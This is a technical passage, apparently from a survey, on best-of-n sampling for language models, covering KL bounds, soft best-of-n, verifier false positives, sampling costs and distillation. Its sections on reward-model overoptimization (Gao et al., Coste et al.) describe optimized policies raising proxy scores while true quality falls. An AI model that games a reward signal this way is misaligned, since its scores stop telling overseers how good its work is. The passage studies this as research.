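It is also hard to tell when the process has converged. Beirami and colleagues constructed a policy with five possible responses, where the best has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the other four share the rest equally. With a few dozen candidates, best-of-n returns the second-best response almost every time, and its KL divergence settles near log 4, about 1.4 nats. Someone who stopped at n = 500 would see no sign that further improvement was possible. The best response starts to appear around n = 10,000, and the divergence then climbs toward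 9.2 nats.

One objection is that language models don't have this limit. A model normally gives every possible next token a nonzero probability, so every string up to the maximum length has some chance of appearing, including the best conceivable answer of that length. Many systems do cut off the least likely tokens when sampling, which makes some strings impossible. Without such a cutoff, best-of-n with a perfect judge would in theory converge to the best conceivable answer within the maximum length as n grows.

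Suppose the ideal answer has 300 tokens and the model typically gives each of them a probability of one half, which is generous. The whole answer then has a probability of about 1 in 2 × 10⁹⁰, so no computer could draw enough candidates to find it.

Thousands of wordings may be equally good, and what matters is their combined probability, so best-of-n can find a correct answer to a math problem even when each wording of it is very rare. But good responses can also be very rare taken together. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Verdun et al., 2025) analyzes a toy model in which tokens are independent and a response's reward is the average of its tokens' rewards, each between 0 and 1. Long responses then nearly all have about the same reward, just as long runs of coin flips come out close to half heads. The chance that a response of L tokens beats the average reward by ε or more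 is at most e^(−2Lε²). To gain 0.1, best-of-n needs at least on the order of 7 candidates for responses of 100 tokens, 22,000 for 500 tokens and nearly 500 million for 1,000.

The toy model doesn't quite describe real text. Whether the rice answer gives four days or ten depends on a word or two, which are no harder to get right in a longer answer. The toy model better fits qualities that build up over a whole text, such as consistently good style. It also suggests a remedy, which is to choose among candidates at every token instead of only at the end. If half of the policy's tokens are good and half are bad, choosing the better of two candidates for each token raises the average reward from 0.5 to 0.75, however long the response is. However, the judge then has to evaluate every step.

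Suppose a better policy devotes half of its output to a kind of answer that the reference policy writes once in a million times. Because of the cap of n, best-of-1,000 can produce such answers at most 0.1 percent of the time, however good the judge is. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) likewise ties the required number of candidates to coverage, measured by how often the better policy gives responses that are more likely under it than under the reference policy by at least a given factor.

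### Whether another method could do better

Best-of-n is a crude procedure, and a more sophisticated method might beat it. Gui and colleagues derived the policy that wins most often against the reference policy at a given KL divergence. It multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by e^(c·u), where u is again the response's percentile and c sets how far the policy moves, and then rescales. This is the solution of the penalized reinforcement learning problem from earlier, with percentiles in place of rewards.

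Best-of-n's win rate is close to the highest possible at the same KL divergence. Gui and colleagues' formulas put the best possible win rate at the KL divergence of best-of-2 at 67.6 percent, against 66.7 percent for best-of-2 itself. At n = 4, the gap is 0.4 points, and at n = 16 it is about 0.01. Other methods can therefore barely improve the win rate, but they could produce the same policy with less computation. Gui and colleagues also trained a model to imitate best-of-n while writing only one response per prompt.

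Beirami and colleagues compared best-of-n with a rule that keeps drawing until a response passes a fixed quality threshold. The threshold rule makes better use of computation. If one response in 16 passes, it takes 16 draws on average and wins 96.9 percent of the time, compared with 94.1 percent for best-of-16. But it diverges from the reference policy by 2.77 nats instead of 1.84, and if the threshold is lowered until the divergences match, it wins only 92 percent of the time.

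All these comparisons use win rate, which depends only on the order of the responses. Sriraman and Block argue that this is the natural measure when people provide only comparisons, since a true numerical reward may not exist. If the size of the reward is meaningful, however, the policy with the highest expected reward at a given KL divergence is the reward-tilted one, which multiplies probabilities by e^(r/β). Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) proved in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that any method with nearly the same expected reward at the same divergence must produce nearly the same distribution.

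Best-of-n does slightly worse than reward tilting by this standard. When rewards are normally distributed, tilting raises their mean without changing their spread, and a shift of s standard deviations produces a KL divergence of s²/2 nats. The reward-tilted policy can therefore match the expected reward of best-of-16 at 1.56 nats instead of 1.84. Under strong assumptions, *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) derives an approximate conversion between the two methods, which implies that going from 16 candidates to 1,024 has about the same effect as halving the penalty β.

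Yang and colleagues also showed that the two methods become equivalent as responses get longer, if tokens are independent, rewards add up over tokens, and n equals e raised to the allowed KL divergence. In *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) extended this result to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones, which is closer to how language models work. They showed that the difference per token vanishes, but the difference between whole responses could still grow. The equivalence also requires e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, candidates for a 200-token response if the allowed KL divergence is 0.1 nats per token.

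For short responses, how closely best-of-n matches the reward-tilted policy depends on how the rewards are distributed. Balasundaram and Rameshwar found that the two are identical only if there is a highest possible reward and the shortfall from it follows an exponential distribution. Otherwise they differ, sometimes by a lot.

### Soft best-of-n

Verdun and colleagues give an example with three responses. The reference policy writes them with probabilities of 75, 20 and 5 percent, and their rewards are 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Only the third is good. Best-of-4 raises its probability from 5 to 19 percent, but also raises that of the mediocre second response from 20 to 50 percent, because selection depends only on the order of the rewards and not on the size of the gaps between them. The expected reward is 0.24. At the same KL divergence, the reward-tilted policy leaves the second response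 at about 19 percent, raises the third to 34 percent and gets an expected reward of 0.32. Best-of-n catches up only at around 50 candidates, when it returns the third response most of the time.

Their alternative, soft best-of-n, draws n candidates as before but picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(r/λ). The temperature λ controls how strongly the choice favors high rewards. As λ approaches zero, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. When λ is very large, it picks almost uniformly and so nearly reproduces the reference policy.

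When λ stays fixed and n grows, soft best-of-n converges to the reward-tilted policy with β = λ. For rewards between 0 and 1, the KL divergence between the two is at most

(1/n) · sinh²(1/(2λ)),

where sinh is the hyperbolic sine. Doubling the number of candidates halves this bound, and Verdun and colleagues proved that no faster rate is possible in general. The relative shortfall in expected reward also shrinks at least as fast as 1/n.

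The number of candidates needed depends heavily on the temperature λ. With λ = 1, 16 candidates are enough to guarantee a divergence below 0.02 nats. With λ = 0.1, the same guarantee requires more than 275,000, because the target policy then concentrates on the very best responses and the method has to find them.

This theorem precisely describes convergence as more candidates are drawn, but the limit is a compromise. Soft best-of-n is designed to stay close to the reference policy, so even in the limit it sometimes returns mediocre responses. With a perfect judge and no reason to stay close to that policy, ordinary best-of-n would be the better choice. Smoothing is more useful when the judge makes mistakes, a case that *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) also examines.

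### Why a perfect judge can be a slow teacher

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof that a reward model that ranks every set of candidates correctly is optimal for best-of-n. The candidate it scores highest always has the highest true reward, so no other way of scoring could do better. The gaps between the scores don't matter. A judge that gives A, B, D and C scores of 0.503, 0.502, 0.501 and 0.500 selects the same answers as one that gives them 4, 3, 2 and 1.

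Reinforcement learning does use the gaps between scores. In its basic form, it makes a response more or less likely in proportion to how far its score is above or below the policy's average. With scores between 0.500 and 0.503, every response is close to the average, so the policy hardly changes.

Multiplying all the scores by a constant would fix this case, and developers routinely normalize scores for such reasons. But a reward model can also give nearly equal scores to the responses that the policy usually writes, with large gaps only between ones it almost never writes. Even if the reward model ranks every response correctly, the policy then learns almost nothing from its own attempts. The same reward model might work well for another policy that writes those rare responses more often.

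Razin and colleagues measure the problem by reward variance, the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses. They prove a lower bound on the training time needed for a given improvement. The bound is proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises it tenfold. They also construct a reward model that ranks everything correctly but makes training arbitrarily slow, and another that gets nearly every pair wrong but scores one good response so far above the rest that the policy quickly learns to write it.

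Razin and colleagues also found the effect in experiments with Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. They used ArmoRM, a strong reward model, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on its preferences and made a sixth by squeezing ArmoRM's scores together without changing their order. After normalization, the squeezed model had perfect accuracy but a variance of 0.11. One of the trained models ordered 66 percent of the policy's own responses correctly but had a variance of 0.63.

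Over six passes through the training prompts, the squeezed model raised the true reward more slowly than the less accurate models. In the first couple of passes, some of the trained reward models even raised it more than ArmoRM itself, which had a variance of 0.26. Across all the reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy was highest, at 0.94. There were few reward models, and one was built to be accurate but slow, so these figures illustrate the theory more than they measure how common the problem is.

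The advantage of the inaccurate reward models was also temporary. With longer training, the true reward of policies trained with them leveled off sooner and sometimes fell. Policies trained with the more accurate models usually reached a given true reward at a smaller KL divergence from the starting policy.

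## Code and mathematics with automatic checkers, and the cost of sampling

Nobody has a perfect judge of chat responses, but programmers and mathematicians can check code and formal proofs almost perfectly. A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the correct one. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules. Either can replace the reward model in best-of-n, scoring each candidate pass or fail. The system then draws n candidates and returns one that passes.

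### How many candidates a rare answer needs

If each candidate is correct with probability p, the chance that at least one of n is correct has the same form as the chance of finding the best response in the previous section:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

To have a 95 percent chance of at least one correct answer, the number of candidates n has to be log(0.05) / log(1 − p), where p is the chance that a single candidate is correct. This is about 3/p when p is small. A problem that the model solves one time in ten needs 29 candidates. At one time in a thousand it needs 2,995, and at one in a million about 3 million.

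The formula holds for a single problem, but using the average p for a whole set of problems overestimates the chance of getting a correct candidate. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the example of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which gets 27 percent of its attempts right on a set of 128 math problems. If every problem were equally hard, ten candidates would include a correct one 96 percent of the time. The actual figure is 61 percent, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems. Most of the extra candidates go to problems that the model has already solved or is unlikely to solve.

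### Ten thousand attempts per problem

The best-known experiment on repeated sampling is in *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024). Two Llama 3 models made 10,000 independent attempts at each problem in four sets: grade-school word problems (GSM8K), harder math problems (MATH), formal proofs in Lean, and programming contest problems (CodeContests). DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct made up to 250 attempts to fix each bug in a fifth set, SWE-bench Lite, which contains real bugs from software projects.

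Brown and colleagues measured the share of problems with at least one correct candidate. They call this coverage, but this section calls it the hit rate because, unlike coverage in the sense used so far, it depends on n. On SWE-bench Lite, the hit rate rose from 15.9 percent with one attempt to 56 percent with 250. The best system at the time solved 43 percent in one attempt. Small models gained even more in relative terms. Pythia-160M went from 0.27 percent on MATH with one attempt to 57 percent with 10,000. But none of the Pythia models solved any CodeContests problems, even with 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models' training data contained too little code.

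The hit rate often grew by a similar number of points each time n increased tenfold, even though the formula above implies that the chance of failing on any one problem shrinks exponentially. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) traces the slower overall growth to a long tail of very hard problems. Each tenfold increase solves the rest of one group of problems and starts to solve a harder group. The growth curve therefore depends on the mix of problems and may differ on another benchmark.

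A high hit rate is only useful if the system can identify a correct candidate. For proofs and code, the checker does this. For GSM8K and MATH, Brown and colleagues had an answer key, but a real user wouldn't, so they also tried choosing an answer without one. They used the most common answer, the answer that the reward model ArmoRM scored highest, or a vote weighted by ArmoRM's scores. All three methods levelled off at around 100 candidates. On MATH, increasing the number of candidates from 100 to 10,000 raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's hit rate from 82.9 to 98.4 percent, while the selection method that improved most went from 40.5 to 41.4 percent.

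Voting picks the most common answer, so if 1 percent of candidates are correct and 40 percent share the same mistake, a larger sample only makes the mistake more certain to win. The reward model could have done better in principle. Brown and colleagues read 105 GSM8K solutions that had reached the correct answer and found sound reasoning in more than 90 percent of them. Since correct answers usually came from sound reasoning rather than lucky guesses, a better judge could have used the reasoning to help identify them.

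### When wrong answers pass the tests

Unit tests cover only the inputs somebody thought of. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) describe a function that should return the positive numbers in a list. One model's version also cut off the decimals, but it passed because the tests contained only whole numbers.

One study tested how much it matters when a checker accepts wrong programs. It used the original tests of two coding benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, as the checker, and much larger sets of tests to judge whether the programs were correct. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. Drawing more candidates doesn't change that share, so many of the weaker models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, however many attempts they made.

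Iyengar gives an exact formula for this ceiling. Suppose the checker passes every correct candidate and also passes a wrong one with probability f, its false-positive rate. Each candidate then passes with probability s = p + f(1 − p), and the system returns a correct answer with probability

(p/s) · (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ).

The first factor is the share of passing candidates that are correct, which n does not affect. The second is the chance that at least one candidate passes, which approaches one as n grows.

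Suppose 10 percent of sampled answers are correct (p = 0.1) and the checker passes 5 percent of wrong ones (f = 0.05). With 29 candidates, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one is correct, but the system returns a correct answer only 68 percent of the time and a wrong one 31 percent of the time. More sampling can raise the success rate only to a ceiling of 69 percent. If just one answer in a thousand is correct, the same checker has a ceiling of 2 percent, because nearly everything that passes is wrong. Raising that ceiling to 95 percent would require a false-positive rate below about 1 in 19,000. An ordinary test suite is therefore no use when correct answers are very rare, but a proof checker can be, provided that the formal statement captures the intended theorem.

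False positives matter less when n is small. Iyengar proves that they lower the success rate by at most n times f, so with ten candidates and a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, they lower it by at most one percentage point. Checkers also sometimes reject correct answers. For 35 of the 122 CodeContests problems that Brown and colleagues examined, the tests rejected at least one solution that the dataset lists as correct. This is less of a problem, since the system can usually draw more candidates.

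In Iyengar's formula, a larger n never lowers the success rate, but it can still make the system worse if returning a wrong answer is worse than returning none. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on Llama 3.1 8B's results on HumanEval. In their model, 58 percent of tasks are easy, and the language model solves them 87 percent of the time. It solves the remaining, hard tasks 13 percent of the time. Every correct program passes the tests, as do a quarter of the wrong ones, and the system returns the first program that passes.

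The table is derived from these figures. Its last two columns give the average value per task if a correct program is worth 1, no program is worth 0, and a wrong program is worth either −1 or −2.

| Attempts allowed | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Value if a wrong program costs 1 | Value if it costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9 | 11.0 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 64.4 | 17.2 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 67.2 | 21.1 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
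| No limit | 71.6 | 28.4 | 0.43 | 0.15 |

The best number of attempts is two in one case and one in the other, even if computation is free. A rejected first attempt raises the probability that the task is hard from 42 to 83 percent, and on hard tasks, 63 percent of the programs that pass are wrong.

Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern with real programs. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they tested. With smaller penalties, the best limit was much higher for some models, and they couldn't explain the difference between models. If a wrong answer is no worse than none, it is best to keep sampling until a program passes. The low limits therefore apply more to uses such as security software, where a hidden bug can do real damage, than to a programmer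 who will read the code.

Stronger models write fewer wrong programs, but Iyengar found on three coding benchmarks that a larger share of their wrong programs pass the tests.

Adding more checks may not help either, if they miss the same errors. Iyengar studied eight language models as judges of math answers, and at least six of the eight accepted the mistake for a third of the wrong answers. A majority vote among judges raises the ceiling on accuracy only if it increases the acceptance rate for correct answers by a larger factor than the rate for wrong ones. Suppose one judge accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 30 percent of wrong ones, while a panel accepts 95 and 40 percent. The panel accepts more correct answers, but an answer it accepts is less likely to be correct. Iyengar found that real judges had this problem on the math questions but not on a set of science questions.

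Stroebl and colleagues used tests written by people and left open what happens when a model writes them. *Verification Trap* (2026) studies this for coding tasks that contain a false premise. With 64 candidates per task, increasing the number of model-written tests from 5 to 30 barely changed how often the system chose a wrong program over a correct one on HumanEval+, and reduced it by at most about three percentage points on MBPP. The paper attributes this to contaminated evidence rather than a shortage of tests. If the model that writes the tests bases them on the false premise, thirty tests can repeat the same mistake as five.

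### What a larger n costs

The cost of best-of-n is proportional to n, while quality tends to grow roughly with the logarithm of n, or more slowly, as with the expected maximum of normally distributed rewards. At the prices Brown and colleagues reported in 2024, an attempt at a SWE-bench Lite bug with the DeepSeek model cost 0.72 cents, so one attempt at each of the 300 bugs cost about $2 and solved 15.9 percent of them. Five attempts per bug cost $10.80 and solved 29.6 percent. At the same price, 250 attempts per bug would have cost $540 and solved 56 percent. Each additional percentage point cost about 63 cents when going from one attempt to five, and would have cost about $20 when going from five to 250.

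Repeated sampling can still save money. Five attempts with the DeepSeek model cost $10.80 and solved more problems than single attempts by GPT-4o, which solved 24 percent for $39, or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 26.7 percent for $51. But a smaller model with more attempts isn't always better. For a fixed amount of computation, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 had a higher hit rate than the 70-billion-parameter version on the math and proof problems, while the larger model was almost always ahead on CodeContests. Iyengar recommends running a small trial with known answers before choosing a model, a number of candidates and a checker. This approach came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, whereas every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

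For chat responses, the returns are smaller still. In *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) used ArmoRM to select responses from up to 3,840 candidates and GPT-4 Turbo to compare the selected responses with those chosen from 120. Averaged over three open models, the win rate was 54 percent with 240 candidates, 59 percent with 960 and 63 percent with 3,840. The last doubling, from 1,920, added less than half a percentage point.

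If GPT-4 Turbo's judgments had always matched ArmoRM's scores, best-of-3,840 would have won 97 percent of the time, because the larger group would contain the best of all 3,960 candidates that often. Much of the extra computation therefore raised ArmoRM's scores without producing answers that GPT-4 Turbo judged better.

### Stopping weak candidates early

A bad response often starts badly, so the system may not need to finish generating it. Speculative rejection, which Sun and colleagues propose, starts far more responses than memory could hold at full length. When memory is about to run out, the reward model scores the unfinished responses and the system drops the worst, for example the lower half. It continues the rest, repeats the process whenever memory fills up again, and finally returns the highest-scoring finished response.

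In one example with 1,000 responses, stopping every response that scored below the eventual winner after 256 tokens would have saved 85.5 percent of the tokens and kept the winner. The winner's score at that point isn't known in advance, so the method drops a fixed share of responses instead. On one graphics processor (GPU), it still reached reward scores that best-of-n needed 16 to 32 GPUs to reach in about the same time.

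Averaged across three models, GPT-4 Turbo preferred speculative rejection's responses to those of best-of-120 in 66 percent of comparisons, slightly more often than it preferred those of best-of-3,840. On Mistral-7B, however, speculative rejection won 69 percent of the time and best-of-3,840 won 76 percent. The savings were also smaller for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, because its short answers left less to cut.

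The method can discard a response that starts slowly but ends well. Most reward models learn from complete responses, so their scores for partial ones are less reliable, and how well early scores predict final ones varies by prompt. The method is also hard to apply to code, because an unfinished program usually won't run and so can't pass a test.

### Training the model to skip the search

Another way to save computation is to train the model to imitate best-of-n in a single attempt, as Gui and colleagues did. The training takes extra computation once, but each answer then takes 1/n as much computation as best-of-n. The training has a precise target because the percentile formula from the previous section gives the distribution of best-of-n's responses.

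*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) trains the model to match the best-of-n distribution. It estimates a response's percentile by comparing it with a few other samples for the same prompt. The training objective combines the KL divergence in both directions. One direction penalizes the model for giving low probability to responses that best-of-n would return, and the other penalizes it for writing responses that best-of-n would rarely return.

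Doing this directly for a large n would require a lot of sampling. Sessa and colleagues instead train the model in repeated rounds, each time to imitate the best of two of its own responses. The best of two responses that are each the best of two is the best of four, so ten rounds would match best-of-1,024 if training worked perfectly. The practical version needs only three responses per prompt at each training step. On Gemma 7B, it achieved higher reward at a given KL divergence than standard reinforcement learning did at any of four penalty strengths. Google used it to train several of its open Gemma models.

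This makes it possible to reach a very large effective n with little compute, which is risky if the reward model has flaws. Sessa and colleagues warn that too large an n eventually leads to overoptimization.

Training a model to imitate best-of-n also loses some quality. In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to write positive movie reviews, using only the direction of the KL divergence that penalizes responses best-of-n would rarely return. Real best-of-n still gave the best combination of high reward and low KL divergence. Their method came closest, producing half of the results that no other fine-tuned model beat on both measures. Fine-tuning on the responses best-of-n selected worked poorly.

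For code, a model trained to imitate best-of-n with unit tests also loses the assurance that the program it returns has already passed them. The program would probably pass, and the developer can run the tests afterwards, but if it fails, the search has to start again.

Some researchers therefore keep the search and train the model to do well with it. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes that one round of imitation can make a model at most as good as best-of-n applied to the original. The alternative is to reward the model for the response that best-of-n selects from its output. The model then learns to mix its best responses with more varied ones, and the variety increases with n. This makes sense when a checker is available, since a failed response does little harm if another candidate passes.

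### Questions without a checker

The formula for rare answers and the cost of sampling apply to any kind of question, but not every kind has an automatic checker. On MATH, selection without a checker missed some correct answers among the samples, even though every question has a single correct answer. Brown and colleagues could measure that shortfall because they had the answer key. For a question about how to break bad news to a friend, nobody can say how many of 10,000 candidates are right, so a system could stop improving at 100 candidates without anyone noticing.

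A program may still be able to check part of an answer. It could compare the number of days in the rice answers with official food-safety advice and reject C, which says ten. But it would pass both A and B, and couldn't determine whether A's added condition is worth the extra words.

Fast progress on checkable tasks is therefore weak evidence about progress on other tasks. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. They report that expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote for one of their evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the nonprofit METR also tested models on tasks that require judgment. METR's staff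 found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The scoring result is more relevant to preference ranking, where the judge also has to score arguments.

These were mostly tests of research skill rather than values, even though the tasks were open-ended. The reviewers readily agreed that the papers were bad. Human review was available, but it was slow and expensive, and best-of-n needs a judgment on every candidate. Choosing the best of 1,000 papers would take 1,000 expert reviews, so in practice another model has to score them.

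## Experiments in which a large model stands in for human judges

When a reward model selects the best of n responses, increasing n can keep raising the scores without improving the responses. Detecting this requires a second judgment of the selected responses by the judges whose preferences the reward model is meant to predict. If those judges are people, each value of n requires a new round of labeling. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by using one large reward model in place of human judges and training smaller reward models to imitate it.

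### One reward model imitating another

Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT as the true reward. This gold reward model scored pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the response with the higher score was always labeled as preferred. The researchers made 100,000 labels this way, set aside a tenth for testing, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. The proxies' training data included the choices but not the gold scores, just as ordinary preference data includes annotators' choices but not their thoughts.

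They then optimized a language model against each proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. They shifted and rescaled the gold scores so that the starting policy's average was 0 and the variance was 1.

A single pool of N responses is enough to evaluate best-of-n for every n up to N. If the responses are ranked from lowest to highest proxy score, the i-th response is the best of a random group of n when the group consists of it and n − 1 responses ranked below it. The probability of this is C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Averaging the gold scores with these probabilities as weights gives the expected gold score for best-of-n.

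One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows what a 12-million-parameter proxy selected as n grew.

| n | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
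| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

With 10 candidates, the proxy selected a correct answer to the riddle, but with 100 it selected "a tornado". Results for a single question vary erratically as the number of candidates grows, but the average over many prompts follows a smooth curve.

### A curve that rises and then falls

The curve is simplest as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues calculated the divergence from n with the usual formula. The average gold score then follows

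R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β are positive constants that they fitted to the results. At small distances the gain is close to αd. The loss, βd², starts out tiny but grows faster.

The curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, equals zero, which is at d = α/(2β). The gain there is α²/(4β). At twice that distance the gain is back to zero, and beyond it best-of-n does worse than a single random draw. Because KL divergence is the square of d, it is four times as large where the gain returns to zero as at the peak.

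With α = 1 and β = 0.25, chosen only to keep the arithmetic easy, the peak is at d = 2, or 4 nats, which best-of-n reaches with about 150 candidates.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, any n between 16 and about 3,000 gives roughly 90 percent of the maximum gain or more, so tuning n precisely has little benefit. The gain also declines slowly as candidates are added, and would disappear entirely only at 16 nats, or about 24 million candidates per prompt.

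The reward has no such peak when the judge never errs. If rewards are normally distributed, the expected reward of the best response rises by about 1.3 standard deviations per unit of d, whether n is 4 or 1,024. In the formula, α is then about 1.3 and β is zero.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats. When they then ran best-of-n with up to 60,000 candidates, about 10 nats, the formula accurately predicted the gold scores. This is much better evidence than a curve fitted after the fact, but it doesn't guarantee that the next extrapolation will work. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that no finite pool of candidates can rule out a downturn at a larger n, since a flaw confined to the top 0.01 percent of scores hardly matters until n is around 10,000.

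The peak may also lie beyond any n that people use. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with open models, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and up to 12,500 candidates per prompt. Their curves resembled the originals, but the decline in best-of-n was hard to see until they flipped a quarter of the training labels. As a remedy, they trained five reward models that differed only in their random seeds and gave each response the lowest of its five scores, so a response needs a high score from all five to win. With this rule, best-of-n showed no decline even when a quarter of the labels were wrong.

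For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found a slightly different law,

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

which rises and falls over a much longer range of KL divergence. They concluded that nats are a poor way to compare the two methods. Best-of-n searches close to the reference policy, while each step of reinforcement learning starts from where the previous one ended and can move the policy in ways that have nothing to do with the reward. At equal proxy scores the two methods look much more alike, though reinforcement learning reaches a somewhat higher peak in gold score.

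A KL penalty didn't raise the gold score at any given distance from the initial policy. It only made the policy stop earlier on the same curve, although Gao and colleagues suspected that other training settings might change this.

### Larger proxies, more comparisons and larger policies

Larger proxies led to better gold scores. With the training data held at 90,000 comparisons, α and β changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count, so Gao and colleagues could predict the peak for a given proxy size. The harmful coefficient, β, shrank as the proxies grew. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed, and β accounted for nearly all of the difference between small and large proxies.

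More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Guessing gives an average penalty of 0.693 per pair on test data. One pass through 2,000 comparisons lowered the penalty to 0.686. Repeating the same data barely helped, with four passes lowering it to 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Larger proxies needed about as many comparisons as small ones to do noticeably better than guessing. This contradicted other results inside OpenAI, so it may be specific to this setup.

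A reward model's loss on test data doesn't always show how well it stands up to optimization. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence of a link between the two when they compared proxy reward models of different sizes trained on different amounts of data. But Coste and colleagues found a counterexample among five proxies that differed only in their random seeds. Optimizing against the proxy with the highest test loss didn't lead to overoptimization, while optimizing against some with lower loss did.

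Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, as one would expect if its responses were already good before optimization. The two policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, although Gao and colleagues had expected the larger policy to exploit the proxy's mistakes sooner. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same for both. A comparison of only two sizes can't establish a trend.

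### Why the comparison budget limits the useful n

Gao and colleagues had a clean rule for how the hump changes with the size of the proxy, but not for how it changes with M, the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If the policy may move at most K nats from the reference policy, they argue, the achievable gain in true reward grows like

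√min(log M, K),

so whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit.

The proof uses a deliberately simple model. Every possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For a new prompt, each response is suitable with probability p, which represents how much prompts overlap and therefore how useful old comparisons are for new prompts. A policy sees M comparisons and then picks a response to the new prompt. Its gain, Δ, is the expected reward of its choice minus the average reward.

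The first half of the upper bound concerns the KL budget. The reference policy picks without any knowledge of the rewards, so the reward of its choice follows the normal distribution. A standard inequality from information theory limits how far an average can rise when a distribution moves by at most K nats. For every positive number t,

tΔ ≤ K + t²σ²/2.

The last term comes from the spread of the normal distribution. Dividing by t gives Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2. Since this holds for every t, we can use the one that makes the right-hand side smallest, t = √(2K)/σ, and get

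Δ ≤ σ√(2K).

This half does not depend on the data, so the limit applies even to a perfect judge. By this bound, best-of-16, at 1.84 nats, can gain at most 1.92 standard deviations. With a perfect judge, it gains 1.77.

The other half of the argument is that the data limit the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and contain no information about any others, so picking a response outside the data gains nothing on average. Any gain has to come from responses that appear in the data and also suit the prompt, and on average there are at most 2pM of these. Even if the comparisons revealed the exact reward of each one, the policy could do no better than pick the highest, so Δ is at most the expected maximum of about 2pM normal draws.

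To bound the maximum, Aouad and colleagues raise e to the power of t times each response's reward above the average. For the highest response, this quantity can't exceed the sum over all the responses, plus 1 to cover the case in which none beats the average. Each term in the sum has an expected value of e^(t²σ²/2), so the total is at most (1 + 2pM)e^(t²σ²/2) on average. Taking logarithms gives

tΔ ≤ log(1 + 2pM) + t²σ²/2.

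This is the inequality from the first half with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so the same choice of t leads to

Δ ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

Both limits hold at once, and they apply to any use of the data, with or without a reward model.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a simple strategy achieves a gain within a factor of √2 of the upper bound when K and the amount of relevant data are both large. The strategy uses the M comparisons to compare every pair in a set of about √(2M) responses, which yields a complete ranking. For a new prompt, it draws about e^K of the suitable responses from that set and returns the highest-ranked one, which is best-of-n with n equal to e^K. Noisy labels don't change the result in the limit, because each response takes part in many comparisons and its share of wins averages out the noise.

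### What this means for n

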